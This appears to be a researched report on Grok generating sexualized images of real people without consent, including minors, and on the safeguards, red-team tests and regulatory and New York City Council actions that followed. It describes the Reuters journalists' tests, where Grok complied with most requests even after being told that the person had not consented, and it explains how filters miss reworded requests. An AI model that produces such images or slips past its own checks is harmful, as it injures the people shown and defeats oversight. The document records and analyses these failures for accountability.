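The number of victims is also unknown. It can't be inferred from the number of images, because one photograph can lead to many images and one image can show several people. *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images* (Mullick, 2026) reported that in August a woman from Wyoming joined a lawsuit alleging that Grok generated thousands of abusive images from her childhood photo. The court has yet to test that claim.

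A count of finished images also leaves out the requests that Grok refused. Calculating a refusal rate would require every request, including those that users deleted and those that Grok ignored. The closest substitute is a test in which nine Reuters journalists gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions. From January 14 to 16, Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases (82%), according to The Independent. The journalists wrote those prompts to probe Grok's limits, so ordinary users may have had more or less success.

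### Musk's denial

On January 14, Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. In the same post, quoted in Tom's Guide's *I’m not aware of it* (2026), he said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal. He added that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes do something unexpected, and that the company would then fix the bug immediately.

The first part concerns only nakedness, so the large counts don't refute it. An image can be sexualized, and even illegal, without showing a naked child. Most of Bouchaud's 30 images showed bikinis or transparent clothes, and the Center counted its 101 under a definition that includes swimwear.

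Other evidence does contradict it. On January 8, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that investigates reports of child sexual abuse material, said its analysts had found criminal imagery of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok. According to The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026), users of a dark web forum had boasted of using Grok Imagine to make sexualized and topless images of girls of that age. The link to Grok is uncertain, since boasts can be false and the origin of an AI image is hard to prove. But AI Forensics had described similar material from Grok's own website and app on January 7, and Ashley St. Clair had complained that users altered a photograph of her as a child. On the day Musk posted, Ireland's police said they had about 200 open investigations into Grok's images. By March they had 244,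 about half of which concerned child sexual abuse material.

Musk may not have known about any of this, and a count of images can't establish whether he did. But "literally zero" was very probably false as a statement about what Grok had produced.

His explanation about hacking is even weaker, because AI Forensics found that users didn't need to get around Grok's safeguards. Simple, direct requests worked. In some of Bouchaud's examples, users wrote sexual requests in ordinary language under pictures that teenagers had posted of themselves, and Grok carried them out.

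## Grok's image safeguards and how they changed in 2026

SpaceXAI already had image safeguards when the surge of December 2025 began. The company told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it filtered requests and finished pictures, moderated content, and checked for known images of child abuse. Ordinary requests for sexualized pictures of real people still got through.

### Seven points at which a company can stop a picture

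| Point | What goes in | Decision | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Pictures and captions collected for training | Which of them the model learns from | The model combines a face and a body that it learned separately |
| Trained refusals | The whole request, often with the conversation before it | Whether Grok declines | Grok declines one wording and accepts another with the same meaning |
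| Prompt check | The user's words | Whether generation starts | The check misses harm that only the photograph reveals |
| Photograph check | The picture the user wants to change | Whether it shows a real person, a child or known abuse | The check misjudges age, above all in the late teens |
| Result check | The finished picture | Whether the user sees it | The check cannot tell whether the person consented |
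| Account and country limits | The user's subscription, record and location | Who may use the tool, and where | A paying abuser gets in, and a harmless free user doesn't |
| Removal after posting | User reports and the company's own searches | Whether to delete the post and penalize the account | Other people have already seen and copied the picture |

The choice of training data has the deepest effect. A model trained on few pictures of naked bodies draws them badly, so leaving such pictures out removes much of the ability. SpaceXAI could not do that while it offered nudity in Grok's spicy mode, but it could still exclude abuse imagery. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points to unproven accusations that the company trained Grok on child sexual abuse material.

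Engineers can also train a model to decline certain requests by showing it many examples. They can get a similar effect with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Grok sometimes declines in its own words, which suggests that SpaceXAI uses at least one of these methods. The Commissioner's summary of the company's list of technical measures doesn't mention refusal training, but the list isn't exhaustive, so the company may still use it.

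The safeguards SpaceXAI described include prompt classifiers that look for key words such as "child". Checking for words is fast and takes little computing power, but a parent designing a birthday card may use the same word as an abuser, and many edit requests contain no such word because the photograph shows the subject.

The company also uses hash lists, which work best on uploaded photographs. A hash is a short code computed from a picture, which lets a service recognize a known abuse image without keeping a copy. One list comes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of such material in the United States. Hash lists can match only pictures that somebody has already identified, so they would miss a girl's school portrait and any new picture that Grok might make from it. Only a classifier that estimates age from the image could catch either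 one.

SpaceXAI said that it filters output as well as input. Checking the finished picture helps because the check doesn't depend on how the user worded the request. Consent is still hard to judge, since a swimsuit picture of an invented model and one made from a neighbor's photograph can look equally harmless to a classifier. With an edit, though, the system has both the original and the result, so software can compare them and detect that clothing has been removed, without knowing who the person is.

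X Corp. told the Commissioner that it suspended accounts for repeated or egregious violations and reported some to law enforcement. By March 6, 2026, acting on reports from users in Canada, it had removed 126 posts that it identified as child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images. SpaceXAI could not give a comparable breakdown for Grok's own website and app, saying it had no reliable way to produce one. Without that count, it also cannot say how well its other safeguards there are working.

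### What a small error rate means at this volume

Suppose that 6,700 prohibited requests arrive each hour, a number borrowed from Genevieve Oh's January count of the images Grok did make. If the safeguards catch a share r of them, the number that get through is

6,700 × (1 − r)

With r = 0.99, a filter that catches 99% still lets 67 images through every hour, or about 1,600 a day.

Several checks in a row can do much better. If three checks each catch 90% of requests and their mistakes are unrelated, then only one request in a thousand passes all three:

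6,700 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 7 an hour

In practice the mistakes are often related. Suppose all three checks miss the same 5% of requests, perhaps because their designers had the same narrow idea of what counts as sexual. Those requests alone produce 335 images an hour, fifty times as many as if the mistakes were unrelated. Another check of the same type would not catch them, but a check for something else, such as missing clothing, might.

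A classifier usually gives each request a score, and the company chooses the score above which it blocks. Making the filter stricter means lowering that threshold, which catches more abuse but also blocks more harmless requests. If 13,300 lawful requests arrived in the same hour and the filter wrongly blocked 1% of them, there would be 133 wrongful refusals, about twice the number of prohibited images that slipped through. Such refusals matter to SpaceXAI because Musk has pitched Grok as an edgier alternative to rivals with more safeguards (Fortune, 2026).

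### The written rules

SpaceXAI's acceptable use policy, which every user accepts, defines what filters should block and sets the rules that users can have their accounts penalized for breaking.

xAI's January 2025 policy banned the sexualization or exploitation of children, violations of privacy, and "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". It did not mention undressing, so a user who put a colleague in a bikini could argue that the picture was not pornographic, and an engineer who built a filter from that text might have agreed. The rule on children was much clearer. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) pointed out that Grok apparently broke the policy when it posted images of minors in minimal clothing around the start of 2026. Some of those images were later taken down.

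The policy in force since August 14, 2026 covers the bikini case. SpaceXSI (2026) forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and any other change to a real person's likeness that puts them in an intimate or sexual context. The ban applies to businesses and developers as well as consumers. Users may not try to bypass the model's rules, remove watermarks, or run websites that sell prohibited images made with Grok. Penalties go up to account termination, and the company reports suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC.

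The newer text also makes enforcement easier. Neither X nor SpaceXAI can verify consent, so a rule that depended on consent would mean relying on the user's word. A flat ban on undressing real people avoids this problem. It is less clear whether the ban covers adults who edit pictures of themselves, because the policy lists undressing as a violation of a person's privacy. The Commissioner observed in June that the terms did not seem to rule out sexualized pictures made with the subject's consent.

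### The restrictions of January 2026

The companies say they learned of the problem on December 28, 2025. That day the @Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two girls, whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16, in sexualized clothing. X started what it calls its crisis protocol, and staff began searching for prohibited posts that had already been published so they could remove them, but the generator kept accepting requests. On January 6, Fortune reported that users could still have it undress women down to transparent swimwear.

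On January 8, SpaceXAI limited image requests to the @Grok account to people with a paid X subscription, which users noticed the next day. The company later told the Commissioner that on January 8 it also blocked requests to the account that would produce sexualized pictures of identifiable people.

The subscription requirement drew most of the attention, although it left other ways of editing free. Futurism objected that paying users could still undress people on command. But the requirement and the block on requests together seem to have helped considerably, since AI Forensics found that by January 13 and 14 a smaller share of @Grok's images showed minimal attire. A subscription requirement alone should reduce the number of images but not the share showing minimal attire, unless subscribers ask for different things from everyone else. The drop in that share is therefore some evidence that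 the block worked, at least on the public account.

The better-known announcement came on the evening of January 14, after most of that fall had happened. X said it had "implemented technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). X also announced a geoblock, a limit based on the user's location, to stop people from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear where such images are illegal. The geoblock applied to both @Grok and the Grok chat inside X.

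X did not name those places, so New Yorkers could not tell from the announcement whether their state was one of them. Gizmodo called the announcement confusing because the rules differed between the @Grok account and the Grok tab on X.

The announcement also did not cover Grok's own website and app. SpaceXAI later told the Commissioner that it had extended its block on sexualized pictures of identifiable people to those services on January 14. But PBS reported that week that the standalone Grok Imagine app was still generating explicit images, and CBS News found on January 26 that X and Grok still let users digitally undress people without their consent.

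### Reuters' two rounds of tests

Reuters journalists tested the January restrictions on their own photographs, and Grok complied with 45 of the first 55 requests. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, they used the Grok chatbot instead of the public account, and invented stories about friends, colleagues and strangers who had not agreed to the edit. In 31 of the 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that the pictures would be used to degrade the person.

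The first round began on the day of X's announcement, so some requests may have reached Grok before the new measures did. The second round, on January 27 and 28, doesn't have that problem. Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67%, compared with 82% in the first round. The difference is about 14 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 55 + 0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 43) ≈ 0.17

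or 17 points. Chance alone could explain the apparent improvement. Neither X nor SpaceXAI answered the reporters' questions about what, if anything, had changed between the rounds.

Grok complied with two in three requests, far above the 1% failure rate in the example above. Although the requests were designed to probe Grok's limits, that rate is hard to reconcile with a working block on sexualized edits of real people, particularly because many of the requests included an explicit statement that the person had not consented, so a filter did not have to infer it.

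Grok failed to produce the requested picture 24 times over the two rounds, but it replied that the request was inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In the others, it gave no answer, returned a generic error or showed a different, apparently invented person. Outsiders can't tell whether a refusal, a filter or a technical fault was responsible. The reporters did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok produced neither, so the test didn't measure how well the safeguards handled the most extreme requests.

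Reuters put identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every time, usually with a warning about consent. This shows that other companies could block such requests with the technology available in January 2026. It doesn't show how many harmless edits the three systems also refuse, which would be the fair way to measure the downside of their safeguards.

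Reuters found that the public @Grok account no longer produced sexualized images in such large numbers. Fontana and colleagues still confirmed cases there in February and March, after X had limited image requests to subscribers and announced that @Grok would no longer undress real people. The users involved were therefore presumably paying subscribers. A handful of them accounted for a fifth of the cases, so suspending users sooner might have noticeably reduced the total.

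### Later changes, from March to August

By March 19, SpaceXAI had limited Grok Imagine on its own website and app to paying subscribers. This extended X's account limit to the services where AI Forensics had found the most explicit material. The company told the Commissioner that people without a subscription lost the Imagine tab but could still make a smaller number of images in Grok's ordinary chat, though some reports described Imagine as closed to free users.

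No test compares those services before and after the March change. The next outside evidence is from June, when *Wired* reviewed public creations on Grok and found photorealistic, highly sexualized pictures of well-known women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. SpaceXAI then removed the pictures *Wired* had found.

The review of hosted pictures shows that the company failed to remove them from its own service until after journalists had found them. The review cannot establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how many requests Grok refused. Some of the pictures may also date from before March.

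In its reply to the Commissioner's preliminary findings, SpaceXAI also reported that it had improved its detection of minors in images and of requests to remove or alter clothing, and had updated its real-time monitoring. It said it was also searching social media sites for prohibited pictures and testing a system that would consider the context of a request. These measures address the weaknesses of a key-word check more directly than a subscription requirement does. The company gave no catch rate for them, so outsiders cannot judge how well they work.

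In August, SpaceXAI replaced the image model with Image 2.0. Tests from January covered an older model and older filters, so their results can't establish how Grok behaved by the end of the year.

### Punishing users or refusing requests

X Corp. and SpaceXAI say that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. X Corp. told the Commissioner that when someone instructs @Grok to make a picture that appears on X, that user initiates and determines any use of personal information. SpaceXAI made the same argument about the person who enters the prompt. Both companies added that people use the tools for personal and artistic purposes, which Canada's privacy law for businesses does not regulate.

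Their conduct partly matches this position. In January, X promised that anyone who had Grok make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July xAI sued a man who, it alleges, used Grok to generate sexualized images of adults and children. There is a reasonable case for pursuing users. No filter catches everything, the user knows whether the person in the photograph agreed, and anyone who looks for a gap in a filter has shown intent. Penalties also don't affect the much larger number of people who want ordinary edits.

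The main objection to relying on suspensions and lawsuits is that they come after the picture exists and, on X, after other people have seen it, whereas a refusal prevents the picture from being made. SpaceXAI must also identify users before it can sue or report them, which it doesn't need to do to refuse a request. *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*, BetaKit's account of the Canadian findings, includes the complaint that the safeguards belonged "at the outset, not after the fact".

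Punishing users only for illegal images also misses much of the harm. The pictures that Reuters obtained showed no full nudity or sex acts, so they might fall outside the US federal law on intimate images. A user who makes a humiliating picture of a colleague may have committed no crime, in which case a company that acts only on illegal images would not punish them. The written ban on undressing covers some of these cases, but only if SpaceXAI enforces it.

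The Commissioner rejected the companies' division of responsibility. Users supply the prompts and photographs, but X Corp. and SpaceXAI built the tool, host it and offer it as part of a business. He also concluded that they could have launched a safer generator at comparable cost. He published no cost estimate, so this conclusion rests more on judgment than on measurement, though the refusals by three competitors give it some support.

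The companies are right that they cannot prevent every abuse, and penalties will still be needed for the cases that filters miss. Their argument is weakest for requests like those from Reuters, where the user told Grok that the person had not consented and Grok made the picture anyway.

### Why three countries lifted their blocks

Indonesia blocked access to Grok on January 10, Malaysia on January 11 and the Philippines on January 16. The Philippines restored access after five days, when SpaceXAI committed to removing specific tools to address child safety concerns. Malaysia followed on January 23, after X introduced additional safety measures, and Indonesia on February 1.

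The blocks gave SpaceXAI a strong reason to act quickly, and the Philippine block secured a commitment about particular tools instead of a general promise. They provide less evidence about whether the safeguards worked. Reuters got its 67% result after two of the three countries had restored access, but its reporters were in the United States and Britain. SpaceXAI can apply different limits in different countries, so the result doesn't show that the company broke its commitments in Asia.

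### What the Canadian investigation found

On June 11, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published the fullest official account of the safeguards. He found that X Corp. and SpaceXAI had broken privacy law because they had not obtained valid consent to use people's personal information for sexualized deepfakes, and because a reasonable person would not consider that use appropriate. His office did not report running its own tests on Grok.

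Companies use a privacy impact assessment to work out in advance how a product could harm people. The Commissioner found that X Corp. had assessed only Aurora, the older image model, and did not add Grok Imagine to the assessment until March 2026, about eight months after Imagine replaced Aurora. SpaceXAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, arguing that the account merely gave users another way to reach existing features. The Commissioner disagreed because @Grok publishes its pictures to everyone who can read the thread.

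SpaceXAI had foreseen that somebody might use Grok to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but it rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its safeguards. One safeguard capped requests from people who had not logged in, to push abusers toward accounts that the company could ban. That reasoning suits a small number of determined offenders, but it did not account for thousands of logged-in users making the same kind of request in public.

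In its updated assessment, X Corp. cited the December episode as evidence that its incident protocol worked, but the Commissioner pointed out that more than ten days passed between the start of the protocol and the first technical limits. X Corp. also said that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It did not give the starting number, and half of 6,700 an hour would still be 3,350. AI Forensics found a much larger reduction in the share of images showing minimal attire, which suggests that it and X Corp. were measuring different things.

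The Commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards were sufficient. They refused, saying that the new measures made a suspension unnecessary, but agreed to the rest of his recommendations:

- an annual audit of the safeguards by an independent third party, with statistics on how well they work
- regular monitoring for sexualized deepfakes that get past the safeguards, and not only after an incident
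- a formal process, within six months, for anticipating privacy problems in new products
- a progress report within three months on clearer warnings and better reporting tools

They also promised quarterly reports with supporting evidence. The six-month deadline falls around December 11, 2026.

He declared the complaint well-founded and unresolved because the companies had not demonstrated that the newer safeguards were effective. This is narrower than finding that the safeguards had failed. The promised audits could show whether they work, which outside tests cannot, because an auditor with access to Grok's records could count refused requests as well as finished pictures.

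### Open cases in Britain and the European Union

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12 into whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of illegal images spreading on its network. The investigation does not cover xAI, Grok's maker. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports Ofcom's explanation that the Online Safety Act limits its power to examine how standalone chatbots create illegal images. Ofcom can therefore investigate images on X, but it has much less power over Grok's website and app, where the more explicit ones appeared.

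In February, Ofcom announced a behavioral audit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Ofcom's researchers were to use X and Grok on X in February and March, through accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on October 14, contains no results from the audit.

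The October update reports one fault, which under certain conditions let accounts that X had not verified as belonging to adults reach pornography behind its age barrier. X fixed the fault immediately when Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom said it was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, setting aside duties to children without making a finding on them. It has not yet issued even a provisional decision. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

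The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission had not reached a decision by December 3, when Vergnolle published an analysis of X's three annual risk reports. None of the reports mentioned Grok. In one, X acknowledged that child sexual abuse material was a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate.

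Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or so closely related to it that the reports should have covered it. Her article is an opinion piece based on a study she has not yet published, and the Commission may read the law differently. If the Commission agrees with her, X would have to assess Grok's image tools, including those SpaceXAI runs for it, as part of its own risks.

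## How the New York City Council compelled SpaceXAI to testify

The New York City Council can make a company answer questions under oath, though unlike Ofcom it cannot fine X or SpaceXAI over Grok's images. In the autumn of 2026 it subpoenaed SpaceXAI, which testified 18 days later.

### Where the power comes from

The Council's power to investigate comes from section 29 of the City Charter, the city's rough equivalent of a constitution. The whole Council, sitting as a Committee of the Whole, and each of its standing committees may investigate the city's affairs and other matters within the Council's powers. Committees can require anyone they consider necessary to the inquiry to attend and answer questions under oath, and can demand papers and other evidence. Private companies are therefore not automatically exempt.

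The main limit is the subject of the inquiry. The Council investigates to oversee the city government and write local laws, not to punish past conduct, and a witness can object that an inquiry serves neither purpose. An AI product that New Yorkers use is at least a plausible subject for a local law on safety or consumer protection.

If a witness ignores a subpoena, the Council has to ask the State Supreme Court to compel the witness under rule 2308 of the Civil Practice Law and Rules, New York's code of civil procedure. If a judge finds that the Council had the authority to issue the subpoena, the judge orders the witness to comply. A witness who still refuses risks punishment for contempt of court. The judge can also send a sheriff to bring a person to the hearing. A company that objects to a subpoena can ask the same court to cancel it without waiting for the Council to seek enforcement.

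Ignoring the Council costs very little until a judge gets involved. The rule provides for a penalty of up to $50, up to another $50 in costs, and compensation for any loss caused by the failure to appear. The Council warned SpaceXAI of penalties or other punishment under city laws and regulations, according to Bot Mutiny, but it is unclear which laws it meant. SpaceX had valued the business at $250 billion in February, so a court order was a far more serious threat than the fine.

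The Council also cannot order changes to Grok, such as switching off image editing. It can pass a law that requires changes and sets fines, but city agencies and the courts would have to enforce it.

Another of its inquiries, into the advertising of prediction markets (services where people bet on future events), suggests what the Council can achieve without such powers. Late in 2026 its investigators reported that users aged 18 to 20 had highly disproportionate losses. A week later, a State Supreme Court justice temporarily barred one of the companies, Kalshi, from letting New Yorkers under 21 trade on sports. The Council said the judge's order referred to its investigators' findings.

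### How the five companies responded

Menin wrote to the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI between September 15 and 17. AI safety was already in the news because Jacob Coxon, an engineer, had just left Anthropic, publicly warning that the technology could get out of control. In *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, Izaguirre (2026) describes city and state governments stepping in while Congress did little and President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax". At the end of September, Trump signed an agreement that relied on voluntary steps by the companies.

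The Council asked for answers by Friday, September 25. Only Meta had agreed to testify by then, so Menin authorized subpoenas for the other four companies, to be served from 9 a.m. on Monday. Over the weekend, three of the four agreed to testify, Stan reported.

| Company | Position on September 25 | What it did next | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Had agreed | Testified on October 5 | Shane Cahill, director of AI policy and legislation |
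| Google | Had declined | Agreed on September 27 and testified on October 5 | Alice Friend, director of AI and emerging technology policy |
| OpenAI | Had not agreed | Agreed on September 27 and testified on October 5 | Morgan Dwyer, head of policy development and operations |
| Anthropic | Had declined | Agreed late on September 27 and testified on October 5 | Logan Graham, head of the Frontier Red Team |
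| SpaceXAI | Had not answered | Received a subpoena, missed October 5 and testified on October 16 | Gabriela Castillo Madrid, senior manager of global government affairs |

Menin said that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI came only because she had threatened them with subpoenas. The timing supports her claim, most clearly for Google and Anthropic, which had at first refused. A month earlier, Alex Camarda of the watchdog group Reinvent Albany had said in City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) that threatening a subpoena can be more useful than issuing one. He was talking about city agencies, but his comment also fits the events of that weekend.

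SpaceXAI still had not answered by Monday, September 28, when Menin and the Council's general counsel, Nwamaka Ejebe, issued the subpoena. It ordered Musk or another company representative to testify a week later. Musk did not have to appear in person, although press coverage often mentioned him.

### What the inquiry was about

In their letter, Menin and Ejebe said that the Council would look at "fast-emerging risks to public safety, cybersecurity, economic stability, privacy, consumers and businesses" to decide whether those risks called for "immediate legislative action". That last phrase has a legal purpose as well as a political one, because it ties the questions to the Council's job of making laws. The Council had also published a set of AI bills on September 25, so it could point to legislation that the testimony would inform.

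Like the list of risks, the hearing was extremely broad. In The Riverdale Press' *Major AI firms will testify in front of city council, Menin says* (2026), Menin's reasons for holding it include warnings from whistleblowers and AI executives, and reports that AI agents acting on their own had hacked government databases or tried to. The witness list in Chen's *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026) includes former employees of three AI companies, as well as city officials responsible for technology, cybersecurity, consumer protection and emergencies. None of the bills Chen describes is specifically about images, though one would let New Yorkers sue over weak safeguards.

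Neither the stated purpose nor the accounts of the subpoena by Stan, Bot Mutiny and The Riverdale Press mention Grok's images. CNBC mentioned the lawsuits over sexual deepfakes when it reported that SpaceXAI had agreed to testify, but as background rather than as the Council's reason for summoning the company. Another part of the letter may have referred to them. Still, the Council sent letters to five companies, four of which had nothing to do with Grok. The evidence points to a general inquiry into AI that SpaceXAI refused to join, rather than an investigation of its image generator.

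The subpoena's wording was still broad enough to cover questions about the images. A sexual picture made from a woman's photograph without her consent is a privacy matter, and the safeguards on a product sold in the city concern consumers there. The Council therefore did not need a new subpoena to raise the subject.

The Council's inquiry seems to have turned to Grok's images gradually. When SpaceXAI agreed to appear, Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the technology committee, said she wanted answers about data privacy, safeguards and whistleblower protections, and pointed to the federal government's growing use of Musk's technology. The images had become part of the inquiry by the hearing three days later, at the latest. The witnesses there included Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament who was in a legal dispute with SpaceXAI over explicit images of her, according to BKReader's *NYC Council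 Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

### Menin's first subpoena and the first to a private company

On the day the Council issued the subpoena, Tissera (2026) reported in *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk's SpaceXAI* that Menin had never used subpoena power before. This differs from the claim in the title of a New York City Council press release from October 16, which calls the subpoena the "Council's First Subpoena to Private Actor".

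Tissera's statement is about one Speaker, and other reporting supports it. City & State reported in August that Menin had issued no subpoenas in her first eight months, although she often talked about strengthening the Council's oversight. In July, she had threatened to issue one to get contracts from the Department of Education.

The Council's statement is about the kind of target and is harder to check. Earlier Councils did issue subpoenas. Menin's spokesperson, Henry Robins, told City & State that the Council had used the power "on rare occasions", but the article doesn't list the recipients. If they were all public bodies or officials, both statements are true. The press release title is also ambiguous, since it could mean the first such subpoena ever or the first by the current members. It is safest to attribute the claim to the Council and to treat Menin's first use of the power as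 established.

City & State predicted in August that Menin would be more likely to subpoena companies than city agencies. That month, Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration had sent nobody to a hearing on a tax on second homes, and Menin did not subpoena it. Subpoenaing the administration could have worsened her already tense relations with the mayor, and the administration might have won in court. SpaceXAI was a politically easier target. That does not make the subpoena of SpaceXAI improper, but it suggests that the Council's choice of whom to compel depends on more than how much it needs the answers.

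### The missed hearing and the agreement to appear

A spokesperson for Menin told Chen that SpaceXAI had responded to the subpoena by the morning of October 5 but would probably send no one. Chen's article doesn't describe the response. The company did not attend, and its reason remains unknown. SpaceX did not reply when CNBC asked for comment.

Izaguirre reported that Musk was one of several AI executives who had said in September that AI development needed to slow down. Musk therefore had no obvious objection to the subject of the hearing, though he could still have objected to a city asking the questions.

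Menin called the absence a "direct violation of the subpoena" and said the Council planned to go to court. Eight days later, on October 13, she announced that SpaceXAI would appear before the technology committee on Friday, October 16, at 10 a.m. She said the company had agreed after the Council said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Finally Agrees To Testify* (2026) also mentions possible court enforcement. SpaceXAI has not given its own account of why it agreed, but the threat of a court order is the most likely reason, since an invitation and a subpoena had both failed to bring it to a hearing.

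The company complied by sending Castillo Madrid, who works in government affairs. Any representative could satisfy the subpoena, so SpaceXAI could choose someone who did not build or test Grok's safeguards. De La Rosa later complained that AI companies had been "unable to produce answers to basic questions", according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026).

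The Charter would also have let the Council demand documents, such as records of image requests Grok had refused, but Bot Mutiny describes a subpoena for testimony only. SpaceXAI would probably have resisted a demand for records more, since it could have argued that they contained trade secrets or users' private information.

### Can a city compel a company based in another state?

New York's courts could have had authority over SpaceXAI even though it is based in Texas. Under the US Constitution, a state court can generally exercise power over an out-of-state company in matters arising from the company's dealings in that state. SpaceXAI offers Grok to New Yorkers and sells them subscriptions. Council questions about how Grok handles their photographs, or what it lets users in the city make, would relate fairly directly to that business.

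The connection is weaker for some of the letter's other subjects. Questions about AI's effect on economic stability, or about the risk of a catastrophe, have little to do with subscriptions sold in Brooklyn. The company could have told a judge that it makes its decisions about such risks elsewhere and that they affect New York no more than anywhere else. The breadth of the inquiry let the Council ask about almost anything, but it also gave SpaceXAI more to object to than a narrow inquiry into Grok's images would have.

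Musk would have been harder to compel. A New York subpoena does not normally reach an individual outside the state, even if he runs a company that does business there. The Council avoided this problem, perhaps deliberately, by wording its order to accept another representative.

SpaceXAI could have raised at least two more objections. Section 29 gives committees the power to require testimony, but Menin and Ejebe issued this subpoena, so a judge might have asked the Council to show that they were acting for a committee. The company could also have argued that federal or state law bars the city from regulating AI models, and that an inquiry into laws the Council cannot pass serves no proper purpose. The second objection looks weaker, because a legislature often needs information to work out what it can usefully do within its powers, and some of the Council's bills concern the city's own agencies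 and contractors.

The Council probably had a good case for making the company send someone to discuss Grok's use in New York, and a weak one for making Musk attend. No judge ruled on either question. The accounts of October 13 describe the Council's intention to go to court, not a case it had already filed. After October 16, there was little left to enforce.

Both sides also had reasons to avoid a ruling. City & State noted in August, when discussing city agencies, that losing in court could weaken the Council's later subpoenas, and the same risk applied here. SpaceXAI risked a court order enforceable by contempt and a decision that other cities could cite if they wanted to question it. By testifying, it met the Council's immediate demand without conceding that the Council could have forced it to. Another out-of-state company that refuses to testify can still make all of these arguments.

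### What the Council has done since the hearing

After the hearing, De La Rosa said that her committee had prepared follow-up letters and would pursue more legislation. BKReader also reported plans for further correspondence. Neither account includes the letters' questions or a deadline for answering them. If SpaceXAI doesn't reply, the Council can issue another subpoena, this time for documents, but it would face the same unsettled questions about its authority.

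The announcements in the New York City Council's *Press Releases* through mid-November and on its home page in early December were about other subjects. They covered only some of the Council's work, and a committee can send letters without announcing them, so the correspondence may be continuing privately.

Menin has kept asking outside organizations to testify. She invited the leaders of ten colleges and universities in the city to a December 8 hearing about protecting students from sexual misconduct, and all ten institutions agreed to testify under oath. She has also written to ask executives of the prediction market companies to appear on December 14.

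## What the October 2026 hearings showed about Grok's images

The best evidence about Grok's images from the hearings is a sexualized image that Council Speaker Julie Menin made of herself with Grok. She had made it by October 16, 2026, nine months after SpaceXAI said it had blocked sexualized pictures of identifiable people. The Council also heard from a British politician who says Grok made such pictures of her, from a former engineer who left the company three months before the surge of December 2025, and from a company witness who gave few details.

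### October 5, without SpaceXAI

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI faced questions on October 5 about many kinds of AI risk. Jumaane Williams, the city's elected Public Advocate, asked them which guardrail they would fight hardest. He also described an exchange with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about how far an AI system might go to preserve itself, according to a release from his office (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). According to the EFE report in Calibre800, Menin asked the companies to commit under oath to withhold any model that failed its safety evaluations.

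Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, also testified. His organization had produced the estimate of three million sexualized images. According to the Center's summary of his testimony, relayed in *Media Monitor* (2026), he told members that eight in ten of the chatbots his researchers tested had helped plan violent attacks, and that an OpenAI model that the company called safer had done worse in their tests. Ahmed may have discussed Grok's images too, but the Center did not present them as his main point.

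### Jess Asato's account

Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament who had campaigned against AI-generated pornography, alleges that Grok generated sexualized images and an abusive video of her without her consent (Tech Times UK, *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images*, 2026). In July, Stanciuc reported that she is suing xAI in the High Court and wants a judge to order permanent safeguards in Grok (*UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026).

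It is not certain which hearing she addressed. BKReader's October 16 article mentions her in a passage that could refer to either day, while EFE lists her among the witnesses on October 5. If EFE is right, Grok's images came up at the first hearing, when nobody from SpaceXAI was there to answer.

The researchers behind the big January counts could not tell whether the person in a picture had agreed to it, but Asato says she had not. She also complains of a video, whereas the counts covered still images.

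Her allegations remain unproven, and the Council can't infer from one victim's experience how many others there are. Press accounts of her testimony also omit when users made the pictures. Pictures from early January would show what Grok produced before the main restrictions, while more recent ones would be evidence that the restrictions failed. SpaceXAI can apply different limits in different countries, so Grok's images of a British politician are only indirect evidence of what it would make for a user in New York.

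### What Menin's image proves

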